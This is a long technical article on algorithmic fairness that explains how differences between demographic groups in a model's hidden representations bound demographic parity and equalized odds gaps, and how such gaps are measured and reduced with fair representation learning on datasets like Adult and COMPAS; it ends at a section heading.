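# Differences between groups in learned representations as a cause of unfair machine learning

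## Background: hidden representations, groups and the argument that links them

Algorithmic fairness is the area of machine learning research that studies whether automated decisions affect groups of people unequally. For example, a lender's model might refuse more creditworthy women than men, or a diagnostic model might miss more disease in Black patients than in white patients. One suspected cause is a difference between groups in the intermediate numbers a model computes when it turns an applicant's file into a decision. These numbers often have a different distribution among women than among men. According to an influential argument, this difference produces the unfair outcomes, and a model whose intermediate numbers had the same distribution in every group could not discriminate.

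Part of this argument is a theorem with a short proof. The rest is a guess about how trained models behave and a causal claim that the usual fairness statistics cannot confirm or rule out.

### From input to representation to decision

Take a bank that wants to know whether a loan applicant will repay. The input, $X$, holds what the bank knows about the applicant: income, debts, years in the current job, perhaps the text of the application letter. A neural network passes $X$ through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the list of numbers at one of them, usually a late one, is the representation, $Z$. What remains of the network, often little more than a weighted sum and a cut-off, turns $Z$ into the prediction $\hat{Y}$: 1 for approval, 0 for refusal. The whole is a chain,

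$$X \xrightarrow{\;g\;} Z \xrightarrow{\;h\;} \hat{Y},$$

in which $g$ stands for everything up to the hidden layer and $h$ for everything after it. Simple models fit the scheme too, as Zhao and Gordon point out in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019): with no hidden layer, $g$ just passes $X$ on unchanged.

The true label $Y$ is whether the applicant would repay. The sensitive group $A$ is the people who share a value of an attribute such as sex, race or age.

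A bank can leave $A$ out of $X$, but the remaining features may still reveal it. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. Although one visit reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, a browsing history with many such correlations reveals a good deal. Ordinary training, which aims at low average error and has no fairness term, can therefore produce a $Z$ whose distribution differs between men and women even when the network is never given anyone's sex. The representation gap is this difference between the distributions of $Z$ in two groups.

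### What counts as unequal

"Unfair" has several precise meanings in this literature, and they conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from group 0 and 1,000 from group 1 apply to the bank, and 800 in group 0 and 500 in group 1 would repay. The shares who would repay, 0.80 and 0.50, are the base rates. Suppose also that, in both groups, the bank's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

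| Criterion | What must be equal in the two groups | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay (true positive rate) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also the share approved among those who would default (false positive rate) | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.90 and 0.20 |
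| Accuracy parity | Share of decisions that are wrong | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Calibration by group | Share who repay among people with the same score | 0.95 of the approved | 0.82 of the approved |

Calibration, in the last row, is strictly a property of scores. A repayment score is calibrated by group if, among applicants with a score of 0.8, 80% repay in group 0 and 80% repay in group 1, and likewise for every other score. The yes-or-no decisions show a similar failure, since approved applicants have a 95% chance of repaying in one group and an 82% chance in the other.

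So the same 2,000 decisions satisfy two criteria and violate three. The demographic parity gap is 0.21 and the equalized odds gap is zero. Different numbers would not satisfy all five criteria as long as the base rates differed and the classifier made mistakes. Zhao and Gordon recount a theorem by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showing that, under those conditions, a yes-or-no classifier cannot have both equalized odds and equal repayment rates among approved applicants.

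Researchers disagree about which criterion to use. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was badly flawed. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. When base rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity. An objection to equalized odds is that it treats the labels $Y$ as correct. Barocas and colleagues observe that if the labels record past injustice, equal error rates measured against them do no good.

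The choice of rule affects both a lender's profit and who qualifies for credit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, to calculate the share of the maximum possible profit a lender would keep under each rule. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3%, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. With the single cut-off, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it considerably harder to qualify than others did. Demographic parity reversed this imbalance.

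### The argument and its proof

Zhao and Gordon trace the idea of matching representations back at least to a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues. The argument goes as follows.

1. The classifier $h$ receives $Z$ and nothing else about the applicant.
2. If $Z$ has a different distribution in the two groups, then some rule on $Z$ approves the groups at different rates.
3. If $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups, no rule on $Z$ can do so.

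This argument motivates fair representation learning, a family of training methods that try to remove group information from $Z$ while keeping what the task needs. Much of its appeal comes from the third step, which applies to every classifier that uses $Z$, including those nobody has built yet. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, imagine a credit bureau that cleans the data, a bank that makes decisions from the cleaned data, and a government regulator that checks the bureau's guarantee. The guarantee on approval rates holds even if the bank cares only about profit, and the bank can keep its repayment records private because the guarantee does not depend on them. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, go further and plan for a buyer of the data who wants to discriminate.

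The proof is short. Any yes-or-no classifier on $Z$ divides the possible values of $Z$ into an approval region, $E$, and the rest. Write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the distributions of $Z$ in the two groups. The approval rate in group 0 is then $P_0(E)$, the probability that a member's $Z$ lands in the region, and in group 1 it is $P_1(E)$. The demographic parity gap is $|P_0(E) - P_1(E)|$. The total variation distance between two distributions is, by definition, the largest value this difference can take over all regions whatsoever:

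$$d_{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \sup_{E} |P_0(E) - P_1(E)|.$$

The classifier's own region is one of those regions, and so

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)| \;\le\; d_{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

If the distance is zero, every classifier has a demographic parity gap of zero (step 3). If it is above zero, some region has unequal probability in the two groups (step 2). The only condition is that the bank applies the same rule to everybody. Setting a separate cut-off for each group makes the decision depend directly on $A$, and the bound no longer applies.

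McNamara and colleagues worked out which decision rule reaches the bound. It approves an applicant exactly when seeing $Z$ does not lower the probability that they belong to group 1. The most unequal decision that a representation allows is therefore the best guess at the applicant's group. They show that the demographic parity gap of any decision is at most $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve in guessing the group from $Z$, averaged over the two groups. That is why so many studies train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts group membership from $Z$. A weak probe makes more errors than the best possible classifier, so using its error rate as $e$ makes the bound look lower than it is.

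Equalized odds needs no new idea. Run the same proof on the people who would repay, leaving everyone else out. Their approval rates are the true positive rates, so the difference in true positive rates is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' repayers. Run it again on the people who would default, and the difference in false positive rates is at most the distance between the two groups' defaulters. Madras and colleagues add the two together and bound the sum:

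$$\Delta_{EO} \;\le\; d_{TV}(P_0^{\,Y=0}, P_1^{\,Y=0}) + d_{TV}(P_0^{\,Y=1}, P_1^{\,Y=1}).$$

"Making the representations match" could therefore mean two things. Overall matching makes the distribution of $Z$ the same in every group ($Z \perp A$) and brings the demographic parity gap to zero. Within-outcome matching makes the distribution the same across groups among people with the same true label ($Z \perp A \mid Y$) and brings the equalized odds gap to zero. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, call these marginal and class-conditional invariance, and note that marginal invariance is the more common target in practice.

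### One gap, several outcomes

A small example shows how much the bound allows. Let $Z$ be a single number that is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in group 0 and mean 1 in group 1. The two density curves cross at 0.5, halfway between the means.

Suppose the bank approves everyone above 0.5. It then approves 31% of group 0 and 69% of group 1, a gap of 0.38. This gap equals the total variation distance, because group 1 has the higher curve exactly in the region above 0.5. The formula of McNamara and colleagues gives the same value. Someone who guessed "group 1" for everyone above 0.5 and "group 0" for everyone else would be wrong 31% of the time in each group, and $1 - 2 \times 0.31 = 0.38$.

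If the bank moves the cut-off to 2, it approves 2.3% of group 0 and 15.9% of group 1. The gap in approval rates shrinks to about 0.14, although the representation has not changed. If $Z$ also has a second coordinate, independent of the first and with the same distribution in both groups, the total variation distance is still 0.38, but a classifier that uses only the new coordinate approves both groups at the same rate. When groups differ in the representation, the disparity in approval rates can therefore be as large as the total variation distance, but there need not be any disparity.

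In the second case, the difference in approval rates fell from 0.38 to 0.14, but the ratio rose from a little over 2:1 to 7:1. The 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compares approval rates as a ratio, so the stricter cut-off is much worse by that standard. McNamara and colleagues prove that a small difference in approval rates for every possible decision does not guarantee a ratio near one, so the ratio needs a separate bound.

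### Where a gap comes from

Each group is a mixture of people who would repay and people who would not, and the distribution of $Z$ in a group is a mixture in the same proportions. With $\pi_a$ for the base rate of group $a$, Parikh and colleagues write

$$p(z \mid a) = \pi_a \, p(z \mid Y{=}1, a) + (1 - \pi_a)\, p(z \mid Y{=}0, a).$$

Two groups can differ on the left-hand side because their base rates differ, because people with the same label have different features in the two groups, or for both reasons.

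Consider different base rates alone. Repayers look the same in $Z$ whichever group they belong to, and so do defaulters. Subtracting one group's mixture from the other's leaves

$$p(z \mid 0) - p(z \mid 1) = (\pi_0 - \pi_1)\,\big[\,p(z \mid Y{=}1) - p(z \mid Y{=}0)\,\big],$$

so the representation gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the distance between repayers and defaulters. The better $Z$ does its job of telling repayers from defaulters, the larger the gap grows. In the bank's case a $Z$ that contained a perfect forecast of repayment and nothing else would have a gap of 0.30, and a probe could use it to guess people's groups better than chance. Parikh and colleagues conclude that the ability to recover group membership from a representation does not by itself explain unfairness.

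The same subtraction explains the figures in the table. Under within-outcome matching, the demographic parity gap is the base-rate difference times the difference between the true and false positive rates, here $0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that this gap never exceeds the base-rate difference.

Groups can also differ in their features within a label. Suppose the base rates are equal, but the repayers in one group include many recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the model places short histories lower in $Z$. A cut-off will then refuse more of that group's repayers. This gap is between people who have the same claim to a loan, and it is the one that bounds the equalized odds gap.

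When both sources are present, they can offset each other. If within-outcome matching holds, the left-hand side of the subtraction above can be zero only if the base rates are equal or if $Z$ looks the same for repayers and defaulters, which would make it useless for lending. So when base rates differ and $Z$ is of any use, overall matching can succeed only by making people with the same label look different across groups, and it also reduces accuracy.

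### Bounding, predicting and causing

The literature often slides between three claims about the representation gap, and they need different evidence.

The bound proved above applies to only some fairness measures. The overall gap bounds the demographic parity gap, and the within-label gaps bound the equalized odds gap, but there is no such bound for calibration by group. Parikh and colleagues show that when group and label are related, overall matching rules out calibration by group for any score that is informative about the label. Zhao and Gordon show that accuracy parity follows from overall matching only if the best decision rule is also nearly the same in both groups. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. A hidden layer may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and if many of them differ slightly between groups, the total variation distance approaches 1, which is already the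 largest possible difference between two rates.

The gap *predicts* disparity if larger gaps go with larger inequalities in decisions, either across models or across groups within one model. The bound gives no reason to expect this, since a gap of 0.38 was equally compatible with disparities of 0.38, 0.14 and zero. It may still be true of trained models. Ordinary training finds the directions in $Z$ that separate repayers from defaulters, and how much those directions also separate men from women depends on the data, so whether the gap predicts disparity has to be measured.

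The causal claim is the strongest, and authors tend to argue for it the least. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) calls it "discrimination via representation", in which groups have distinct intermediate representations and the network bases its decisions on the group membership it has implicitly learned. Its examples are a network that identifies a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, where ophthalmologists see no cue, and credit scoring from raw text that carries demographic information about its author. *FairFLRep* (2025) repeats the claim in nearly the same terms, but says only that such decisions *can* lead to biased outcomes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which too few training examples from a minority leave its members in a sparse region of $Z$, where the decision boundary rests on different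 assumptions about which features are reliable. According to the paper, this distorts the explanations that standard tools give for the model's decisions for that group.

Du and colleagues describe a test of whether a classifier uses the group information in $Z$. An investigator finds the direction in $Z$ that corresponds to the sensitive attribute, then adds that direction to the representations of various inputs and checks whether the predictions change. A variant computes the derivative of the prediction along the direction. In their example, an image classifier for doctors became much more confident along the direction for "not woman". This test is better evidence than a probe, which can show that group information is present in $Z$ but not that the classifier uses it. However, it examines one direction at a time and gives little information about how whole distributions differ.

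Observed statistics alone cannot always identify the cause of a disparity, as Hardt and colleagues prove by constructing two worlds. In the first, the best available score adds together a person's financial record and a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, which has no bearing on repayment once the group is known. Most people would call that profiling. In the second, the best score is simply the person's wealth, which determines the chance of repayment whatever the group, though one group has more of it. With suitably chosen numbers, the joint distribution of group, label and score is identical in both worlds. If $Z$ is the score itself, then the representation gap, the gaps within each label and every disparity in the decisions are also identical, so even exact measurements of these quantities could not show which world the bank is in. Retraining the model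 with a smaller gap and checking whether the disparity falls has a better chance of identifying the cause. The result still needs careful interpretation, because training a model to match the groups also changes what $Z$ contains about repayment.

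## How the difference between groups is measured

The bound on approval rates uses the total variation distance, and computing it requires the density of $Z$ in each group. Researchers don't have these densities. They have a sample of people, with perhaps a thousand numbers for each person, so papers report another kind of distance or the score of a probe, which are easier to estimate. These substitutes can disagree so much that the gap between groups is zero under one measure and large under another.

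Two pairs of normal distributions show many of the disagreements between the measures. In both pairs, $Z$ is a single number. The shifted pair is the earlier example, with variance 1 and means of 0 and 1. In the stretched pair, both means are 0, and the standard deviation is 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The table gives the true value of each measure, assuming groups of equal size where group size affects the value.

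| Measure | Shifted pair | Stretched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Difference of means | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, squared (Gaussian kernel, width 1) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Characteristic function distance, squared (standard normal weights) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 1 | 0.80 |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 1 |
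| Mutual information | 0.16 bits | 0.13 bits |
| AUC of a logistic regression probe | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| AUC of the best possible probe | 0.76 | 0.70 |

### Distances between distributions

The difference of means, $\lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert$, is the easiest measure to estimate, since it only requires averaging each coordinate of $Z$ within each group and subtracting. It ignores everything else about the distributions. In the stretched pair it is zero, yet a bank that approved everyone above 1.36 would accept 9% of group 0 and 25% of group 1. *FairProp* (2026), a paper on models of networks, bounds the demographic parity gap by the sum of a term for the distance between group means and terms for the spread within each group, which remain when the means are equal.

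Parikh and colleagues retrained the last layer of a model on Dutch census data, with a penalty on the difference in average score between women and men with the same label. The difference fell to zero from 0.041 for one label and 0.028 for the other. But the equalized odds gap rose from 0.055 to 0.08, because the shapes of the score distributions still differed.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares more than the means. It relies on a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that scores how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. Then

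$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(Z_0, Z_0') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Z_1, Z_1') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Z_0, Z_1),$$

where $Z_0$ and $Z_0'$ are two random members of group 0, and likewise for group 1. In words, it is the average similarity within each group, minus twice the average similarity across groups. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the distributions are identical. With a linear kernel, as Oneto, Donini and colleagues, in *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, note, it reduces to matching means.

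An estimate of MMD replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of people in the sample. If the within-group averages pair each person with themselves, the estimate is too high by an amount proportional to one over the size of the smaller group. For two samples of 50 from the same standard normal distribution, the squared estimate averages 0.017, though the true value is zero. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this bias. Choosing the kernel's width is harder, because a wide kernel blurs fine differences and a very narrow one makes everybody dissimilar to everybody else.

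Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, compare the groups' characteristic functions, $\varphi(t) = \mathbb{E}\,e^{i\langle Z, t\rangle}$. A characteristic function is a kind of Fourier transform, and it determines a distribution completely. The squared distance is

$$\text{CFD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{T}\,\big|\varphi_0(T) - \varphi_1(T)\big|^2,$$

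with the frequencies $T$ drawn from a weighting distribution such as the normal. In practice one draws a limited number of frequencies and averages the squared differences at those points, so a difference that shows up only at other frequencies goes unnoticed. With standard normal weights this is the same quantity as the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, which is why two rows of the table agree. The choice of weights therefore raises the same problem as the choice of width. For training, Sinigaglia and colleagues match each group to a standard normal distribution instead of matching the groups to each other, which they say is simpler and more stable.

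The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, apply to predictions, is

$$D_{CS} = -\log \frac{\left(\int p_0\,p_1\right)^2}{\int p_0^2 \int p_1^2}.$$

The estimator of the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence uses the same three averages as MMD, but takes the logarithm of each before combining them. Liu and colleagues recommend this divergence partly because they consider it a tighter bound: for normal distributions, it never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard alternative. This is a weak reason to prefer it, because a smaller number is useful as a bound only if it still limits the disparity, and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence may not. For example, suppose a tenth of each group falls in the same interval of width 0.001, while the rest of group 0 is spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the rest of group 1 between 3 and 4.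 The total variation distance is 0.90, but the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 0.16, less than in either pair in the table, because squaring the densities gives the shared spike nearly all the weight. Hidden layers often have such spikes, since a common activation function turns every negative number into exactly zero.

Liu and colleagues also see an advantage in the divergence giving less weight to differences in scale between the groups. But the groups in the stretched pair differ only in scale, and a bank could use that difference to discriminate.

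The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. When $Z$ is a single number, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, $\int |F_0(z) - F_1(z)|\,dz$, and can be estimated by sorting the two samples. It limits the difference in average score for any model whose score changes slowly with $Z$, but it does not limit the difference in yes-or-no decisions. For example, if $Z$ always had an even second decimal in group 0 and an odd one in group 1, the Wasserstein distance could be 0.01 while the total variation distance was 1.

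The transport problem takes a lot of computation when there are many coordinates. Oneto and colleagues instead use the Sinkhorn divergence, which adds a penalty that makes the problem easier to solve. It then subtracts half the value obtained by comparing each distribution with itself, so that identical distributions have a distance of zero. They prove that a small MMD on the training tasks carries over, on average, to new tasks. They could not extend the proof to the Sinkhorn divergence without a formula for the bias of its estimate.

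The Fréchet distance treats both groups as normal and compares their means and covariance matrices:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1 - 2\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The Gaussian formula for the Fréchet distance uses only each group's mean and covariance, which are estimated from the sample. Two groups with the same mean and covariance therefore get a distance of zero, even if one has a single peak and the other has two. For one-dimensional data, the formula is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. It gives 1 if only the means differ, by 1, and also if only the standard deviations differ, by 1, so the result doesn't show whether the groups differ in mean or in spread.

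Mutual information measures how much $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the group: $I(Z;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid Z)$, where $H$ is entropy. McNamara and colleagues derive a second bound on the demographic parity gap from the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Z)$. Mutual information can be estimated with a probe that outputs probabilities. The probe's average log loss is at least $H(A \mid Z)$, so subtracting it from $H(A)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Mutual information also depends on group sizes. If one group is 1% of the population, it cannot exceed about 0.08 bits, even when $Z$ identifies every member.

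### What a probe's score implies

The bound of McNamara and colleagues, $1 - 2e$, equals the total variation distance $d_{TV}$, where $e$ is the best possible probe's error rate averaged over the two groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares a probe gets right in the two groups, so the best possible probe scores $1 - e = (1 + d_{TV})/2$. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) reaches the same result from the error rate of an optimal "auditor". This maximum is 0.69 for the shifted pair and 0.66 for the stretched pair. Apart from luck in the test sample, a balanced accuracy of $b$ from an actual probe shows only that the distance is at least $2b - 1$. Ordinary accuracy is unsuitable because always guessing the larger group can score 90%.

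A probe can underestimate the difference between groups. Parikh and colleagues tested this with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that also gives a density for $Z$, so they could compute the total variation distance directly and compare it with a probe's result. On the Adult census data, after overall matching, the distance was 0.10, which limits a probe's accuracy to 0.55, and the method's own probe reached that ceiling. On COMPAS, a set of court records, the distance was 0.125 and the ceiling 0.56, but the probe reached only 0.52. The distance inferred from that probe would be 0.04, about a third of the computed one. The computed distances are exact only for the fitted densities, which are themselves estimates.

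Most papers report a probe's AUC instead of its balanced accuracy, and the formula does not apply to AUC. The best probe's AUC is never below $(1 + d_{TV})/2$ and is usually above it. In the shifted pair, applying the formula to the AUC of 0.76 would give a distance of 0.52, but the true distance is 0.38. Parikh and colleagues describe their probes' AUCs as lying below the ceiling, but on Adult the highest AUC was 0.58 and the ceiling was 0.55. An AUC can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling applies only to balanced accuracy.

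The measured difference also depends on the type of probe. Logistic regression scores people by a weighted sum of the coordinates of $Z$. In the stretched pair its best weight is zero, so everyone gets the same score and the AUC is 0.50. A probe that predicts "group 1" for anyone far from zero in either direction would have an AUC of 0.70. Even when a linear probe is at chance level, a linear classifier can make unequal decisions, as the bank with a cut-off at 1.36 shows.

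### Many coordinates and few people

For a single number, a histogram is enough to estimate the total variation between two groups. The estimate is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares in each bin. With 50 bins per coordinate, two coordinates need 2,500 cells, and a histogram over a hidden layer with a thousand coordinates is impractical. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, therefore build a separate 50-bin histogram for each coordinate and report the average distance across coordinates. They treat the Wasserstein distance the same way.

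The average over coordinates can be far below the distance between the full distributions. Suppose $Z$ has 1,024 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and the group means differ by 0.1 in every one. The distance in each coordinate, and so the average, is 0.04, but the distance between the full distributions is 0.89. The average is a reasonable way to rank attributes, but it cannot replace the total variation distance in the bound on approval rates.

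Averaging over coordinates also ignores how they vary together. Suppose $Z$ has two coordinates, each standard normal in both groups, with a correlation of 0.9 in one group and −0.9 in the other. Every coordinate-by-coordinate distance is zero, the difference of means is zero, and a linear probe performs at chance. But the total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.71, and the Fréchet distance, which uses the covariances, is 2.3.

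In many dimensions, MMD can miss a large difference between groups if the kernel is too narrow. For example, suppose the representation has 100 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 and a mean that differs by 1 between the groups. A probe could identify the group almost without error, but with a kernel of width 1 the squared MMD is below $10^{-23}$, because typical points are so far apart that their kernel similarity is almost zero. A common remedy is to set the width to the typical distance between two points.

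Small samples inflate histogram estimates of the distance between groups. When 60 people from each of two identical groups fall into 50 equally likely bins, the estimated total variation distance averages about 0.48. With 1,000 people in each group, it is still about 0.12. Alloula and colleagues saw this in HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images. They tested on 1,000 images, and the smallest group had 60. Even when they split the images at random, the distance exceeded 0.25. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* proves that the error in an estimated distance is at most the sum of the errors in the two groups' estimated densities, so a large sample from the majority group does not make up for a small sample from the minority group.

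A random split of the data is a good control, and Alloula and colleagues include one for each dataset. In their simplest test, a network classified red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. The distance between its representations of digits below five and of the other digits was 0.17. The distance between red and green digits was about half that, close to the result for random groups. Without the control, one might have concluded that the network's representation depended on colour.

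### Scale, layer and population

Multiplying every coordinate of $Z$ by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the model's decisions unchanged. Total variation, mutual information and the performance of the best possible probe also stay the same. For the shifted pair, though, the difference of means and the Wasserstein distance rise from 1 to 10, the Fréchet distance rises from 1 to 100, and the squared MMD with a kernel of width 1 falls from 0.18 to 0.03. These four measures can therefore be compared between two models only if the models' representations are on a common scale. A training method that penalises the Wasserstein distance can also reduce it just by shrinking $Z$.

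The measured difference also depends on the layer. Zhao and Gordon use the fact that the total variation distance between two groups is never larger in a model's outputs than in its representations. Likewise, the distance is never larger in a later layer than in an earlier one, and Alloula and colleagues warn that in early layers it can be too large for a bound to be informative. The drop near the output can be sharp. Parikh and colleagues trained a network to detect edema, fluid in the lungs, from chest X-rays. Among patients with the same label, probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.98 from the hidden layer but only 0.61 from the final risk score. Wasserstein distance, however, can grow from one layer to the next, because a layer with large weights can stretch the gap.

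The measured gap also depends on who is in the test sample. When the bank's $Z$ forecast repayment perfectly, the representation gap was 0.30. The same model would have a gap of zero on a test sample with equal numbers of repayers and defaulters in each group. Parikh and colleagues therefore treat the ability to recover group membership as depending on both the model and the evaluation data. Alloula and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people with the same label, but this measures only the gap within each label.

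### Plots as evidence

Many papers also plot the representations, usually with t-SNE, which places each person's $Z$ as a point on a page so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. Researchers then colour the points by group. Liu and colleagues, for example, support a claim about existing fairness methods with t-SNE plots of Adult coloured by gender. Separated colours are some evidence of a gap, but mixed colours are poor evidence that the groups match, because t-SNE distorts distances and densities, its output changes with its settings, and two dimensions cannot preserve all the structure of a thousand. Even without distortion, the shifted pair would look like two heavily overlapping clouds, although the groups' approval rates could differ by 0.38.

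### Whether the measures agree

The measures agree better on trained models than the constructed examples might suggest. Alloula and colleagues computed total variation, Wasserstein and Fréchet distances between patients grouped by age, sex, race, insurance, X-ray view and several other attributes in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays. Attributes with a large distance between groups on one measure tended to have a large distance on the others. The three measures also gave similar results when the researchers used them to predict which groups need their own training data.

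This evidence covers only the ranking of attributes within a model that was not trained to match the groups. In such a model, a large difference between groups, such as the one between frontal and side views of the chest, is likely to affect means, spreads and shapes all at once. But training a model to shrink one measure can remove the differences that count towards that measure and leave the rest.

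Parikh and colleagues saw this in an exploratory study of the edema task, with one training run per setting. Probes recovered sex from the ordinary model's representation with an AUC of 0.96. After a transformation that matched the groups' means and covariances, which should bring the Fréchet distance close to zero, the AUC was still 0.65 to 0.85. Another method expanded $Z$ with random nonlinear features, then erased the information available to linear probes. Linear probes then scored close to chance, but nonlinear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91. Training with an MMD penalty did better, with AUCs for sex between 0.51 and 0.65, but the AUC for detecting edema fell from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.82.

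## Census, credit and court records: training a model to match the groups

Researchers developed fair representation learning on tabular data, in which each person is a row and the columns hold facts such as age, job and debts. The methods use very different machinery, but most of them minimise a sum of the same kind:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{measured gap between the groups}.$$

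The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller gap. Ordinary training is the case $\lambda = 0$.

### The datasets

| Dataset | People | Label to predict | Share positive | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income over $50,000 | 25% | 32% women; 10% in the smaller racial group |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffends within two years | 45% | 19% women; 34% white |
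| German credit | 1,000 | Good credit risk | 70% | 31% women |
| ACS income | 195,665 | Income over $50,000 | 41% | 47% women; 62% white |
| ACS travel time | 172,508 | Commute over 20 minutes | 48% | 47% women; 62% white |

Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and COMPAS from court records in Broward County, Florida. The two ACS tasks use the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Frances Ding and colleagues assembled these tasks in 2021 as successors to Adult.

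Comparisons are safest within a single paper, because two papers that name the same dataset may be solving different problems. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, treated age as the sensitive attribute in Adult, whereas most later papers use sex. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, dropped columns they considered uninformative and binned Adult's continuous columns. Sinigaglia and colleagues give the sensitive attribute in German credit as gender in one place and age in another.

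### Prototypes and autoencoders

The 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues describes each person by their similarity to $K$ prototypes, $v_1, \dots, v_K$, which are points that training places among the data. A person with features $x$ belongs to prototype $k$ with probability

$$M_k(x) = \frac{e^{-d(x, v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x, v_j)}},$$

where $d$ is a distance, so the nearest prototypes get most of the probability. The loss has three weighted terms:

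$$L = A_z \sum_k \big|\overline{M}_k^{\,0} - \overline{M}_k^{\,1}\big| + A_x \sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2 + A_y \sum_n \text{CE}(y_n, \hat{y}_n).$$

In the first term, $\overline{M}_k^{\,a}$ is the average probability of prototype $k$ in group $a$, so the term is zero when the two groups have the same average for every prototype. The second term is smaller when a blend of the prototypes, $\hat{x} = \sum_k M_k v_k$, is closer to the person's original data. The third is the cross-entropy between the label and a prediction $\hat{y} = \sum_k M_k w_k$, where $w_k$ is prototype $k$'s score, between 0 and 1.

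Two groups can have the same average prototype probabilities and still be approved at different rates, because $\hat{y}$ is computed from each person's own probabilities. Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores 1 and 0. Everyone in group 0 has probability 0.5 for the first, while in group 1 half the people have 0.9 and half have 0.1. Both groups average 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1. If the bank instead used each applicant's probabilities to draw one prototype at random, and looked at nothing else, equal averages would make the two groups' distributions identical, and every rule would approve them at the same rate.

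Louizos and colleagues replaced the prototypes with a neural network and the difference of averages with MMD. Their model is a variational autoencoder. An encoder turns a person's features $x$ and group $s$ into a normal distribution over $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from a random draw. For each person, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x, s)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, s)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

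The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes storing information in $z$ by pulling everyone's $z$ towards the same standard normal distribution. Because the decoder receives the group separately, storing the group in $z$ would increase the penalty without improving reconstruction.

This design encourages independence but doesn't enforce it. Louizos and colleagues also point out that when the label is correlated with the group, a $z$ trained without labels may be useless for prediction, so they added a classification term and a second layer of hidden variables tied to the label. But the label can bring group information back into $z$, so their final objective also subtracts $\beta$ times the squared MMD between the two groups' representations. To save time, they approximate the MMD with 500 random cosine features instead of computing it exactly,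 which requires a kernel value for every pair of people in a batch.

Oneto and colleagues later applied MMD and Sinkhorn penalties to a representation shared by several prediction tasks, adding a penalty for each task to the total loss.

### Training against an adversary

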